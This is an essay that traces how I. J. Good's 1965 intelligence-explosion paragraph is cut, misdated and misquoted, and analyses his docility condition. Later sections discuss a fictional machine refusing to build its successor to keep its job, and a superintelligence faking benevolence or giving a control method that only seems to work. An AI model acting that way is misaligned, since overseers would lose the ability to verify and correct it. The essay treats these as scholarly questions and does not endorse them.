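# How I. J. Good's 1965 passage on the ultraintelligent machine is cut, joined and misdated in quotation

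## I. J. Good, his 1965 paper and the paragraph people quote

I. J. (Irving John) Good (1916–2009) was a British statistician. In 1965 he published a long essay on machines cleverer than people. He wrote that such a machine could design a better one, and he called what would follow an "intelligence explosion". Writers on artificial intelligence still quote the paragraph containing that phrase, but they often leave out the end of one sentence, a condition about keeping the machine under control. Even fewer quote the paper's opening sentence, in which Good says that human survival depends on building the machine soon.

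Good took his doctorate in mathematics at Cambridge and in May 1941 joined Bletchley Park, the British wartime code-breaking centre, where he worked on the German navy's Enigma cipher under Alan Turing. Turing had a method for adding up evidence for and against a hypothesis as it came in. In the statistician David Banks's interview *A Conversation with I. J. Good* (1996), Good recalled asking Turing one morning whether this was really Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Turing supposed it was. The two men also talked about machine intelligence and automatic chess. Good later built much of his career on Bayes' theorem, at a time when most statisticians had little use for it, and Virginia Tech's *In Memoriam* (2009) describes him as one of the founders of modern Bayesian inference.

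Good changed jobs often in the years around the paper. According to the biography on the IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good* page, he worked at the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research body, from 1962 to 1964, then at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory until 1967, when he moved to Virginia and stayed. He signed the paper from Oxford and the Atlas laboratory, but he had finished a first draft before he held either post, and he thanks a typist at the Institute in a footnote.

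### What the paper is about

Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) appeared in volume 6 of *Advances in Computers*, a series of edited volumes from Academic Press. It runs 58 pages, from 31 to 88. Most of the paper is about the brain, although its famous paragraph is about machines surpassing people.

Good held that to design such a machine we need to understand more about the human brain, or human thought, or both. He built on the work of the psychologist Donald Hebb, who had proposed that concepts correspond to the activity of large groups of neurons called cell assemblies. Good modified the theory by stressing the smaller groups inside each assembly, the subassemblies. In his version, some subassemblies stay active for a few seconds after their assembly falls quiet. Because assemblies share subassemblies, this leftover activity makes related ideas more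 likely to come up next. He used this to account for recall, attention span and the flash of inspiration, and he conjectured that sleep gives half-formed subassemblies time to settle. The section on assemblies runs to twenty pages, compared with about four for the section that contains the famous paragraph.

Recall, for Good, was a kind of library search. A person trying to remember a name has clues, much as a library customer has index terms, and the brain has to find the memory that fits them best. He wrote the relation as

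log P(D | W) = log P(D) + I(D : W)

where D is the document or memory, W stands for the clues taken together, and I(D : W) is the amount of information the clues provide about D. In words, a memory comes to mind more readily if it was likely to be wanted anyway, or if the clues point to it strongly. (This is Bayes' theorem again, in logarithms.)

Good also treated meaning as a practical matter. If each proposition had a hundred possible wordings and a brain stored wordings instead of meanings, it would need 100 × 100 = 10,000 associations to link two propositions, rather than one. Good admitted that the hundred was a guess, but on any plausible number, storing meanings takes far fewer associations. He concluded that an artificial brain would need to reduce associations in the same way, which is why a paper about building a machine discusses semantics at length.

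Three decades later, Good told Banks that two things had provoked the paper: Hebb's 1949 book, and the Perceptron, a network of simple artificial neurons that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had devised and that Good had evaluated for IBM. He said the paper was based on neural networks and a subassembly theory of the mind, and mentioned its suggestion that artificial neurons might signal to one another by tiny radio transmitters. He did not mention the intelligence explosion in that answer. One recollection after so long is weak evidence of what he had thought most important in 1965, but it suggests that he remembered the paper for something other than the paragraph people quote.

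The paragraph opens a section called "Ultraintelligent Machines and Their Value", which Good included because the machine would be very expensive and he wanted to consider what it would be worth. He had to answer an objection from B. V. Bowden, a computer pioneer, who had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since the usual method of making human brains is easier. Good agreed that a machine of merely ordinary intellect would be a waste of money. But he thought it fairly probable that engineers who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the price. In his view, Bowden had overlooked the intelligence explosion that would follow, which was Good's reason for thinking that a little more money would buy a far more capable machine.

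He then turned to raising the money. A hundred billion dollars might pay for simulating every neuron in a brain, at ten dollars each, though he doubted that backers would put up more than a small part of such a sum before somebody had built the thing. All of this is a case for construction, and the survival sentence at the head of the paper gives the reason for urgency. (Good no longer believed that sentence by 1998.)

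### The argument in three steps

The famous paragraph has five sentences, and the argument is in the first three. Put in order, it goes like this:

1. Call a machine *ultraintelligent* if it "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities. So an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than any human engineer, and could design a machine better than itself.
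3. The better machine could design a better one again, and so on. This is the *intelligence explosion*, and it leaves human intelligence far behind. People would therefore not need to invent anything after the first ultraintelligent machine, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to control it.

Good's definition requires a machine that far surpasses every human at all intellectual activities, including the design of machines. A program that beats every human only at chess or only at algebra does not meet it.

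Much, but not all, of the second step follows from the definition. Suppose human engineers have built the first such machine, M1, and that it is about the best they can do. M1 is a far better designer than they are, so it should be able to design a machine better than itself, M2. By the same reasoning, M2 can design something better than itself, and so on. This doesn't establish how large each improvement would be or how long it would take. If every gain were half as large as the one before, the machines would keep improving forever without passing a fixed ceiling, and "explosion" would be a strange word for that. The argument also depends on a better designer always having something better left to design. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, which is a stronger claim than the three sentences support.

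Good had explained a little more of the mechanism some years earlier, in a lecture at an IBM laboratory published as a research report, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). He imagined a machine costing perhaps a hundred million dollars and set to work designing its successor. At that point, he said, an "explosion" would clearly occur, and people would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines. He guessed that no mechanical brain would be much use until it was near a "critical size", so the world would pass quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many exceedingly good ones. His claim about speed rests on this conjecture about when artificial brains become useful, which is not part of the definition in the 1965 paragraph.

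In the 1959 lecture, Good also warned that the result might be "a Utopia or ... the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem, and said the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving human beings. He had therefore already attached a condition to his argument before he wrote in 1965 that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The two conditions differ, but both times he put a requirement on the machine's conduct right beside his description of the explosion.

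In the 1965 version, Good attaches the docility condition only to the claim in the paragraph's third sentence, that the machine is "the last invention that man need ever make". He predicts the explosion in the second sentence, without that condition. Good thought, in other words, that a machine could set off the explosion whether or not anyone could control it, but that only a docile one would let people stop inventing.

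### What gets left out

In *Our Final Invention* (2013), a book on the dangers of artificial intelligence, the documentary filmmaker James Barrat drew attention to the missing pieces. In an extract published by the website io9 as *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, he says that the paragraph rightly appears in books and papers on the subject, but that two important ideas, the survival sentence and the docility condition, are "almost always" left out.

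Barrat does not say how many quotations he looked at or name a writer who made either omission, so "almost always" is the impression of someone who had read widely in the field. It may well be right, but it needs checking against actual quotations. He also does not separate the two omissions, and a writer can easily make one without the other.

His own handling of the paragraph is instructive. He first prints it cut short, with an ellipsis after the words "ever make", and paraphrases the argument in that form: after the explosion people would have nothing left to invent, because machines would meet all their needs. Only then does he point out what is missing and print the sentence again with its ending restored and in italics. A reader who goes on to the next few paragraphs gets Good's full sentence. A reader who copies the block quotation and stops does not, and at least one person seems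 to have done roughly that. A course page at Roanoke College quotes the last-invention clause, gives Barrat's book as its source, and ends with an ellipsis where the docility condition should be. (The same page does include the survival sentence.)

Even the restored version is incomplete. Barrat calls the sentence about docility the last in the paragraph, but two short sentences about science fiction follow it in Good's text.

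Barrat's block quotation and the Roanoke page both have *marked cuts*, omissions shown with an ellipsis or a bracket. In an *unmarked cut*, the writer puts a full stop or a closing quotation mark where Good's sentence carries on, so the reader has no sign that anything is missing. For example, *All quotes from Irving John Good* at organism.earth ends the paragraph at "ever make", with a full stop that Good did not put there. A reader would take the sentence to be complete and think Good said without reservation that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last thing people need invent.

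Marking a cut is honest, but the cut can still mislead. The three dots may replace a list of references or the condition on which the whole claim depends, and a reader who trusts the writer will usually assume that nothing important is missing. A suspicious reader who checks the original at least knows where to look.

Good's sentence about survival, which gives his stated reason for wanting the machine, appears two pages before the famous paragraph. Someone can therefore quote the whole paragraph, without needing an ellipsis, and still leave out that reason. No punctuation convention covers this kind of omission, and none really could, since every quotation leaves out nearly all of the work it comes from.

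A quotation can leave out part of the paragraph without misrepresenting Good. A writer who wants only his definition of an ultraintelligent machine, for example, can quote just the first sentence. But quoting the last-invention clause as Good's prediction without the condition he attached to it makes his claim stronger than it was. And a writer who presents Good as an early prophet of danger, or as an early enthusiast, is relying on the rest of the paper, even if they quote none of it. A cut changes what Good said if someone who saw only the shortened version would come away with a belief about his view that the printed text contradicts.

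## What the paper says, sentence by sentence

Good opens the paper, on page 31, with a one-sentence paragraph: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." (The hyphen is an accident of printing.) He claims that humanity will not survive unless someone builds the machine soon, but not that building it would be enough. He doesn't say how soon, and he names no threat that the machine would remove. He gives no reason for the claim in the rest of the introduction either, and comes closest to giving one later, in the value paragraph. He doesn't define an ultraintelligent machine until two pages after this sentence.

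In the next paragraph, Good discusses how engineers might build an ultraintelligent machine. He expects the first one to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". He doesn't guess how later ones will work, because ultraintelligent machines will design them all. This is the main idea of the intelligence explosion, without the name. He mentions it in passing as something that will happen, with no condition about control. He then jokes that man will probably construct "the deus ex machina in his own image". A deus ex machina was a god whom ancient dramatists lowered onto the stage by crane to rescue the characters, so the term suits a machine that human survival depends on.

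The rest of the introduction is mostly a plan of the paper, with some remarks on method. Good expects the machine to learn through reward and punishment, and he thinks teaching it will be like teaching a child. He makes no apology for speculating, since a field needs speculation most when it is young, and he does not promise a blueprint. He writes that the machine will not reach the drawing board "until many people have talked big, and others have built small".

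Eight paragraphs and a section heading separate the survival sentence from the famous paragraph, so leaving out the survival sentence is a choice of what to quote, not a cut inside a quotation. To include both, a writer would have to quote Good twice or skip two pages with an ellipsis. The docility condition, however, is in the same sentence as the words people most like to quote, so leaving it out means cutting that sentence.

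### The famous paragraph

Section 2 opens on page 33 with the definition. Good introduces the term as a mathematician would, with "Let an ultraintelligent machine be defined as", so the definition leaves open whether anyone can build one.

Good compares the machine with "any man however clever", meaning one person at a time. But a large team would build the first machine, drawing on a great deal of accumulated engineering. A machine could far surpass each member of that team without surpassing the team as a whole, and in the next step it has to improve on the team's work. Perhaps the words "far surpass" are strong enough to cover this, but Good doesn't discuss it.

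In the second sentence, Good states the design premise, that the machine "could design even better machines". After a semicolon, he writes that the explosion "would then unquestionably" follow. He puts "intelligence explosion" in quotation marks, as people often do with a new phrase or a figure of speech.

Halfway through the sentence, the verb changes from "could", which describes what the machine is able to do, to "would", which describes what happens. A machine might be able to design a better one and never do it, so Good also has to assume that the machine will do so on its own or that somebody will get it to. He leaves this assumption out of the paragraph, though he comes back to it almost at once.

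Just before the full stop, Good gives three references in brackets, all to his own earlier work. Because they are part of the sentence, a full quotation of it must include them.

The third sentence joins the last-invention clause to the docility condition with a comma. Good begins it with "Thus", so he means it to follow from the intelligence explosion. He uses the verb "need", so people could go on inventing things but would no longer have to, since the machines would do it better.

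Good requires the machine to be docile enough to *tell us* how to control it, which is not quite the same as "if we can control it". He seems to assume that people will not know how beforehand and that the machine will have to teach them. This fits a later remark in the same section, where he wants the machine to handle ordinary language well so that its instructor can teach it quickly and it can later teach the instructor. The machine must therefore be somewhat docile before people can control it, and Good does not explain where that docility would come from. He also applies the condition only to the first machine, and does not address whether the machines it designs, or the ones designed by those, would be docile too.

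The paragraph ends with two more sentences, about science fiction. Good finds it curious that people so seldom make "this point" outside science fiction, though it is not obvious which point he means. He adds that it is "sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously". The remark leads into the next paragraph, where he takes a science-fiction story seriously, but it reads like a closing flourish when quoted alone.

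### The machine that refused, and Bowden

In the story, which Good doesn't name, a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to be "put out of a job". The story challenges the step from "could" to "would", because the machine is able to set off the explosion but declines. Good replies that this would not stop even a selfish machine from getting better. It could keep its job and add new equipment to itself bit by bit, and so "improve itself out of all recognition".

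The reply works only against a machine whose sole worry is being replaced. It doesn't address a machine that has no interest in improvement, or one that regards being changed beyond recognition as being replaced. Still, the paragraph is evidence of how Good thought about docility. A few lines after stating the docility condition, he considers a machine that refuses to do its work, which is hardly docile. He treats its refusal only as a possible obstacle to the explosion and then explains how the explosion could happen anyway, so he evidently did not think it depended on an obedient machine.

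The next paragraph answers Bowden's objection that human brains are easier to make in the usual way. Good mentions that a speaker at a recent engineering meeting made a similar point, though he does not know whether it appeared in the published report. He takes this to show that "highly intelligent people can overlook" the intelligence explosion, and he gives no other examples of people missing it.

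The explosion does not answer Bowden by itself, because in Good's argument it starts from an *ultraintelligent* machine, and Bowden was talking about a machine with the intelligence of a man. Good gets from Bowden's machine to his own by estimating that doubling the cost would be enough, and he gives no grounds for the figure. A reader who knows only the famous paragraph will have seen the word "unquestionably" without knowing that, in the reply to Bowden, the machine that starts the explosion depends on a guess about cost.

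From there he goes on to what the machine would be worth and who might pay for it.

### The forecast on page 78

Good dates one step toward the machine. He thought that by about 1980 people working very closely with computers would have done things impressive enough to attract large grants. He then spends about forty pages on communication, recall, cell assemblies and meaning, and returns to the future only in Section 9.

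In the Conclusions, on page 78, Good thinks it "more probable than not" that somebody will build an ultraintelligent machine "within the twentieth century" and that it will be "the last invention that man need make", because it will lead to an intelligence explosion. He adds that this will change society in an unimaginable way. He puts the word "conclusions" in quotation marks and describes them as mainly his own opinions, as he thought they had to be in a paper on this subject at that time.

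The docility condition is missing, and the section contains no other condition on the machine's conduct. The word "control" appears a few sentences later, but there Good is describing a computer and information-retrieval system that the machine will have under its control.

One could read the forecast as if the condition were hidden inside the probability. On page 33, the machine is the last necessary invention only if it is docile. On page 78, Good thinks it more likely than not that somebody will build the machine before 2001 *and* that it will be the last necessary invention. Put the two together, and he must have thought it more likely than not that somebody would build a docile one in that time. With B for "built in the twentieth century", L for "last necessary invention" and D for "docile":

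P(B and L) > 1/2, and L requires D, so P(B and D) > 1/2.

The inference is valid, but Good probably never made the estimate it leads to. He had promised "summarizing remarks" in the Conclusions, and people leave things out of summaries. He was more likely repeating his page 33 claim in a shorter form and left out the condition. Nothing in the section suggests that he had changed his mind about that condition.

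On page 78, Good himself printed the last-invention claim without the condition, so a writer who quotes it from there has not cut the condition. The wording usually shows which page a quotation comes from, because Good wrote "need *ever* make" on page 33 and "need make" on page 78. A quotation that stops at "need ever make" omits the condition, while one that stops at "need make" omits only the reason, the clause about the explosion. The sentence on page 33 is the better guide to what Good believed, since he was setting out the argument there rather than summarizing it.

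In printed order, the pieces are:

| Piece | Place | Words from the text | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival sentence | p. 31, first sentence | "depends on the early construction of" | Humanity will not survive unless somebody builds the machine soon. |
| Paragraph after it | p. 31 | "who am I to guess" | People will design the first machine; machines will design all the rest. |
| Definition | p. 33, sentence 1 | "any man however clever" | An ultraintelligent machine far outdoes every person at every intellectual activity. |
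| Design premise | p. 33, sentence 2 | "could design even better machines" | Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could do that better too. |
| Explosion | p. 33, sentence 2 | "there would then unquestionably be" | Machine intelligence would then leave human intelligence far behind. |
| Bracketed references | p. 33, end of sentence 2 | "see for example refs." | Good points to three earlier pieces of his own. |
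| Last-invention clause | p. 33, sentence 3 | "the last invention that man need ever make" | After the first such machine, people would not have to invent anything. |
| Docility condition | p. 33, end of sentence 3 | "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" | This holds only if the machine will explain how to control it. |
| Science-fiction remark | p. 33, sentences 4 and 5 | "so seldom outside of science fiction" | Few people make this point except in fiction, which sometimes deserves attention. |
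| Science-fiction story | Section 2, second paragraph | "put out of a job" | A machine unwilling to build its successor could improve itself. |
| Bowden paragraph | Section 2, third paragraph | "highly intelligent people can overlook" | A merely human-level machine would waste money, but double the cost might buy far more. |
| Conclusions forecast | p. 78 | "the last invention that man need make" | Somebody will probably build the machine before 2001, and it will make further human invention unnecessary. |

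### The copies people read

How much of this a reader sees depends on the copy. A scan of the printed pages is best for checking a quotation, because it keeps the page numbers, line endings and superscript numbers. The pages are numbered across the whole volume. In the contents list for *Advances in Computers, Volume 6* (1965) on dblp, an online computer science bibliography, Good's paper follows a chapter on information retrieval that ends on page 30, so page 33 is the third page of the paper.

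The text is also on the web in a transcription that Robert J. Bradbury, a computer scientist, made in September 1999 and last changed that November. It is easy to paste from, so it is a likely source for quotations online. It includes Good's table of contents with the original page numbers but doesn't mark the page breaks in the text. A reader can work out that the famous paragraph is on page 33 only because it opens a section that starts there.

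Bradbury probably scanned the pages and used text-recognition software, since many of the mistakes replace a letter with one that looks like it. The reference list has "Scicnce" for "Science", "Butterwortb" for "Butterworth" and "Riot." for "Biol." He also left in notes to himself. In one, he questions the spelling of "Flery", the name given for the author of a book on polymer chemistry, who is the chemist Paul Flory. Another, "CHECK SUPERSCRIPT", comes just after the paragraph about raising money, in which Good works out how likely success would have to be to justify the expense. The transcription gives the probability as "about 108", which is impossible because a probability can't exceed 1.

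Good's own figures show roughly what belongs there. He had valued the machine at a million "keynes", a unit named after the economist, and doubted that backers would put up more than a thousandth of one. The money would break even if the chance of success were

0.001 ÷ 1,000,000 = 10⁻⁹,

or one in a billion. If Good wrote 10⁻⁸ and the software lost both the raised position and the minus sign, the result would be the "108" that Bradbury queried. A chance of 10⁻⁸ is ten times the break-even figure, so it would make sense as one that justified the spending.

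Mistakes of this kind fall mostly on numbers, symbols and names, and the passages people quote are plain English. These passages can also be checked against an independent source, the 1993 essay *Technological Singularity* by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. Written six years before Bradbury made the transcription, it quotes most of the famous paragraph and part of the Conclusions forecast. The two texts agree word for word wherever they overlap, except that Vinge leaves out the hyphen and the bracketed references.

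Virginia Tech, where Good taught for the later part of his career, issued a reprint in 2005 as Technical Report 05-3. The reprint is only three pages long, while the paper is 58. The abstract in the university's catalogue record consists of the first two paragraphs of the introduction, so it begins with Good's sentence about human survival. It includes neither the phrase "intelligence explosion" nor the docility condition.

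A different abstract circulates on other sites, including the entries for Good in the philosopher Pablo Stafforini's online bibliography and on organism.earth. It has neither the survival sentence nor the docility condition. There is no sign that Good chose to leave them out. On ScienceDirect, the publisher's platform, the abstract on the page for Good is headed "Publisher Summary".

Whoever wrote the summary built its six sentences almost entirely from Good's own. Two come from the start of the famous paragraph, two from the introduction and two from the Conclusions, all with small changes. Good's "Let ... be defined as" has become "is", as though such machines already existed. Where he wrote that meaning and memory "both will need embodiment", the summary has "both needs embodiment", a slip that the bibliographic sites have copied along with the rest.

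The summary breaks off after the design premise, at the point where Good's sentence has a semicolon and goes on to the explosion. It therefore omits the phrase that made the paper famous, and the last-invention clause with it. This clears the summary of one suspicion. Nobody could have taken the last-invention clause from it, so it cannot be where writers picked up the habit of quoting that clause without the condition. But it offers no help to someone who looks the paper up to check a shortened quotation and goes no further than the abstract. (Organism.earth does at least link to a PDF of the paper.)

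### What the hyphen can show

In the printed survival sentence, the typesetter split "ultraintelligent" across two lines, with a hyphen after "ultra". Good's title, section heading and definition all spell the word without a hyphen, so the hyphen here only marks the line break. Anyone who copies the sentence into lines of a different length has to decide whether to keep it, and software may keep it automatically.

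Bradbury's transcription has several hyphens of this kind. "Ultra-intelligent" appears in the survival sentence, the design premise and a few other places, though the unhyphenated form is much more common. "Sub-assemblies" appears among dozens of uses of "subassemblies". The best evidence is in the reference list, where the publisher Butterworth appears twice as "Butter-worth". The name has no hyphen, so at least those two must be left over from line breaks in print.

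The abstract in the Virginia Tech record has the reverse pattern. It has "ultraintelligent" in the survival sentence but hyphenates the word four sentences later, in the remark that ultraintelligent machines will design the later ones. Bradbury has no hyphen there. A likely explanation is another line break, where one copyist kept the hyphen and the other removed it.

The hyphen usually doesn't show which copy a writer used. Someone who quotes the survival sentence with "ultra-intelligent" may have pasted it from the transcription, copied it too literally from a scan, or taken it from another writer who had done either. The spelling without the hyphen may come from reading the scan with ordinary care, using the Virginia Tech abstract, or tidying up the transcription.

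Bradbury's transcription has the hyphen in both the survival sentence and the design premise, but the quotation page at organism.earth has it only in the survival sentence. The page's compiler therefore did not paste both sentences unaltered from Bradbury. The compiler might have pasted them and corrected only one, or worked from another source, and the spelling doesn't show which.

Sometimes the hyphen doesn't come from a copy of Good's paper. Gizmodo's extract from Barrat's book has "ultraintelligent" in the quoted definition but "Ultra-intelligent" in the paper's title. The transcription, the Virginia Tech record and the ScienceDirect page all give the title without the hyphen. Barrat may have typed the hyphen himself, or the title may have run over a line in his book and the website kept the hyphen.

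The material a quotation includes is often better evidence of its source than the spelling. Flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964* reproduces the footnote in which Good lists the talks behind the paper and thanks his typist. Neither abstract includes that footnote, so the blogger, or whoever the blogger copied from, must have had more of the paper than an abstract.

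## Quotations that stop before the condition about docility

The philosopher David Chalmers quotes the paragraph on the first page of *The Singularity* (2010), an article in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. He includes the definition, the premise about machine design and the intelligence explosion. He then ends the sentence about the last invention at "ever make", replacing Good's comma and the condition about docility with a full stop and not marking the omission.

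### Six quotations with the same ending

The journal later published two special issues of replies to Chalmers. Uziel Awret's *Introduction* (2012) to the first opens with the same passage and makes the same unmarked cut. Awret very likely took the passage from Chalmers. His next sentence, about Vinge introducing the term "singularity" in 1983, is word for word one of Chalmers's, and he then names a 1932 short story that Chalmers mentions in a footnote. The hyphen in Awret's "ultra-intelligent" in the definition, which Chalmers doesn't use, is slight evidence against this, but Awret could have added it while retyping. If he did copy the passage, Chalmers chose where it ends in both papers.

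Awret also presents the passage as the place where Good "predicted the coming of a technological singularity". In the sentences Awret quotes, Good says only what would follow if somebody built the machine. His prediction that somebody will build it comes on page 78.

Five years before Chalmers, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) also ended the passage at "ever make" with a full stop, using it as an epigraph on page 22 of *The Singularity Is Near*. It appears directly below a long extract from Vinge's 1993 essay that ends with a runaway "beyond any hope of control". Read after Vinge, Good seems to have had no thoughts about losing control, because Kurzweil has left out the words in which Good mentions it. (Vinge's essay itself quotes Good with the condition in place.) A page earlier, Kurzweil does write that the Singularity will "amplify the ability to act on our destructive inclinations", but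 that danger comes from what people might do with the technology, whereas Good's condition concerns a machine that people might be unable to control.

The most surprising case is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group concerned mainly with the danger from superintelligent AI. The first answer in MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, which explains what an intelligence explosion is, quotes the passage with the same unmarked cut. Much of the rest is about whether anyone could make such a machine safe. The FAQ answers "Probably not" to the question of whether programmers could build in constraints that stop it from harming people. MIRI had every reason to include Good's condition, so deliberate trimming seems unlikely. The first answer ends by recommending Chalmers's article, and its writer may have taken the quotation from there.

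A shorter example is History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, an entry on a website of historical notes. It ends the quotation after "ever make", with a full stop and a closing quotation mark. The next lines mention that Good advised Stanley Kubrick on the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* and call HAL, the film's computer, "paranoid". Apart from this description of a fictional machine that is not docile, the entry has nothing about control.

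In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner quoted the passage with the same cut, putting a full stop after "ever make". It is the epigraph to *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, the chapter of his online essay series Situational Awareness in which he argues that AI systems able to do AI research could fit ten years of progress into one year or less. The punctuation suggests that he copied the passage from another quotation. Good put "intelligence explosion" in double quotation marks, and Aschenbrenner ordinarily uses double marks too, but the epigraph has single marks, as it would if its source had enclosed the whole passage in double ones. History of Information prints the passage that way, though he may have found it elsewhere.

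These six quotations aren't a random sample, so they can't settle whether Barrat was right that writers "almost always" leave the condition out. But if some of them are copies of others, the condition may be missing mainly because a few writers decided it was dispensable and others copied them without seeing the original.

Some writers quote past "ever make". The neuroscientist Christof Koch gives the whole sentence, including the condition about docility, in *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* (Scientific American, 2015), a review of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. His ellipsis after "left far behind" replaces only Good's three bracketed reference numbers, whereas Chalmers omits the condition with nothing to alert the reader. The condition is relevant to Koch's review, which goes on to discuss what Bostrom calls the control problem, the question of how to engineer such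 machines so that the results are safe and beneficial.

### What the condition limits

In his third sentence, Good makes a claim of the form "X, provided that Y". X is that people will not have to invent anything after the first ultraintelligent machine, and Y is that this machine is docile enough to explain how they can control it. A quotation that ends before "provided" makes this conditional claim look unconditional.

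Since Good does not make the explosion depend on Y, the cut leaves that argument as it was and changes only what he concludes from it. In ordinary English "provided that" also implies that X fails if Y does, so his view and the shortened version differ in one case:

| First machine | Does the explosion follow? | Can people stop inventing, according to Good? | Can they, according to the cut version? |
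|---|---|---|---|
| Docile enough | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Not docile enough | Yes | No | Yes |

The people at MIRI worry most about an intelligence explosion that humans can't control. The shortened sentence has Good claiming that even then people would have nothing left to invent.

Leaving out the docility condition also makes Good's reasoning look worse than it was. He begins the sentence with "Thus", as a conclusion from the intelligence explosion. But it doesn't follow that people can stop inventing just because machines have become far better at it. The machines might invent nothing that people want, or refuse to share what they invent. Good's conclusion needs the docility condition to connect the machines' ability with human needs.

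If the machine isn't docile, people will need at least one more invention, a way of controlling it. They would have to come up with it themselves, against a machine that is better at inventing than they are. Read this way, the condition about docility is integral to Good's claim, because control is the one thing people could not leave to an ultraintelligent machine unless it was willing to help.

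The machine's conduct may also affect whether the explosion happens, though Good thought otherwise. Chalmers qualifies each step of his own version of the argument with "absent defeaters", meaning that the step will happen unless something prevents people or machines from using their abilities. One such defeater is a lack of motivation. He suggests that machines cleverer than people might not want to create their successors, perhaps because people had designed them that way. Docility could then prevent an explosion, if the machine's owners told it to wait. Good treated a machine's refusal only as an obstacle to get round, and did not discuss the possibility that people might want it to refuse.

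Good's claim may be wrong even when it is quoted with its condition. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) take the title of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* from Good's phrase, though they set out their case in the opening sections without quoting him. They argue against a view they think is common among people who expect superintelligent AI, that everything depends on getting the machines to do what people want, because the machines can then solve all the other problems. Good's full sentence comes close to that view, since docility is its only condition. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that some problems will arrive before any such machine can help, and that some solutions, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only if people work on them before the explosion. If they are right, people would still have things to invent even with a perfectly docile machine on the way, though most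 of these would be institutions rather than devices.

They also list the danger of a takeover by whoever controls the superintelligence. Good's machine is docile enough to tell "us" how to keep it under control, but he doesn't say who "us" is. A machine that told only its owners would satisfy them, but everyone else might still want further inventions.

### Asking the machine how to control it

The difficulty inside the condition itself is that people will learn how to control the machine only if it is already, to some degree, doing what they want. Barrat saw this, and the Roanoke College course page quotes him: control "isn't a given", and "the machine will have to tell us itself". (A student with only that page to go on would naturally take the idea to be Barrat's.)

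The condition isn't strictly circular, because a machine could honestly tell people how to restrain it without being docile in any other way. If people asked early enough, they could use the answer to control the rest of its behavior. Good's "enough" suggests that he was thinking of some such minimum level of docility.

Asking the machine how to control it also has an advantage over designing the restraints by hand. MIRI rejects filters and built-in prohibitions because they "pit human design skills against superintelligence", a contest people should expect to lose. Good's approach avoids that contest, because a willing machine can use its intelligence to give people a far better method of control than any they could have worked out themselves.

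But people would have trouble telling a good answer from a bad one. If they asked how to control the machine, a docile one would describe a method that works, while one that wanted to be free would describe a method that only seems to work. By Good's definition, the machine far surpasses anyone who might check its answer. MIRI argues that machines with many different aims could do better by "faking benevolence until they are powerful", so good behaviour in a test may prove little. Good's condition requires the machine to be docile, and a helpful answer is likewise weak evidence that it is.

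People would also have to understand the machine's answer. Situational Awareness forecasts systems whose behaviour "we couldn't even begin to understand". Such a machine might be willing to tell people how to control it and still fail to make them understand the method. Good expected the machine to teach well, which may be why he didn't see this as a problem.

Even a correct answer could go out of date, because the first machine designs a better one, and a method that controls the first may not work on its successor. Chalmers discusses the same problem in terms of values. He writes that people might build a machine whose values they approve of and still find that later machines don't have them. Saving the world in a crisis might require a powerful successor at once, with no time to get its values right, or the values might change by accident. If he is right, one honest explanation from the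 first machine would not be enough. Each new machine would also have to be docile, or the one before it would have to make sure that it was.

Good's condition is hard to meet, though this does not show that he was wrong to attach it. A reader who sees the shortened sentence has no reason to consider the difficulty.

### "Need ever make" and "will ever make"

Writers who paraphrase the last-invention clause can change it by dropping the word "need". A University of Cambridge article, "Humanity's Last Invention and Our Uncertain Future", reports that for Good the machine would be the "last invention" that mankind "will ever make", where Good wrote "need ever make". The article puts only "last invention" in quotation marks, so its quotation is accurate and the change is in the paraphrase around it. A blog post, Afflictor's *This Machine Would Be The 'Last Invention' That Mankind Will Ever Make*,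 reproduces the opening of the article.

Good's word "need" leaves people free to go on inventing, whereas "will ever make" is a forecast that they will stop. That could be because machines do all the inventing or because nobody is left to invent anything. The second possibility suits the Cambridge article, whose writer soon raises the fear that technology "is the very thing that will end us". But it has no basis in Good's clause, which is about people who still exist and no longer have to invent.

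Good had used similar language in his 1959 IBM lecture, where he said that after the explosion "it will no longer be necessary for people to work". In the 1965 clause he applies the same idea of release from necessity to one kind of work.

The Cambridge writer may have been paraphrasing the forecast in Good's Conclusions, on page 78, rather than the famous paragraph on page 33. The article reports Good as saying that somebody will build the machine in the near future, that it will be the last invention, and that it will lead to an intelligence explosion. The forecast follows the same order. In the paragraph on page 33, the explosion comes first and the last-invention clause follows from it. Only "ever" points to page 33, and a writer could easily add that word without having seen it there. If the paraphrase does come from page 78, its writer dropped "need" and Good's probability for the forecast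 but did not cut the docility condition, because Good had left it out there.

The blogger then turned the paraphrase into a headline and put quotation marks around all of it. A reader who knows the post is about Good could reasonably conclude from the headline that "will ever make" is his wording.

Titles tend to omit "need". "Humanity's Last Invention" and *Our Final Invention* are noun phrases, so they have no verb for "need" to modify. The headline of Gizmodo's extract from Barrat's book has a verb but still omits "need": the machine "may be the last thing we ever invent". Readers know that titles have to be short, but a title does harm when someone remembers it as Good's claim. Without "need" and the docility condition, a statement that people could stop inventing if the machine were docile becomes a statement that they will stop.

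### Whether the cut can be defended

Chalmers has a reasonable defence for leaving out the docility condition, up to a point, because it is irrelevant to his argument. He cites Good for the intelligence explosion and restates the reasoning for it directly after the quotation. His formal argument runs from human-level AI to AI that surpasses every human, then to AI as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. None of its premises concerns whether people still need to invent things.

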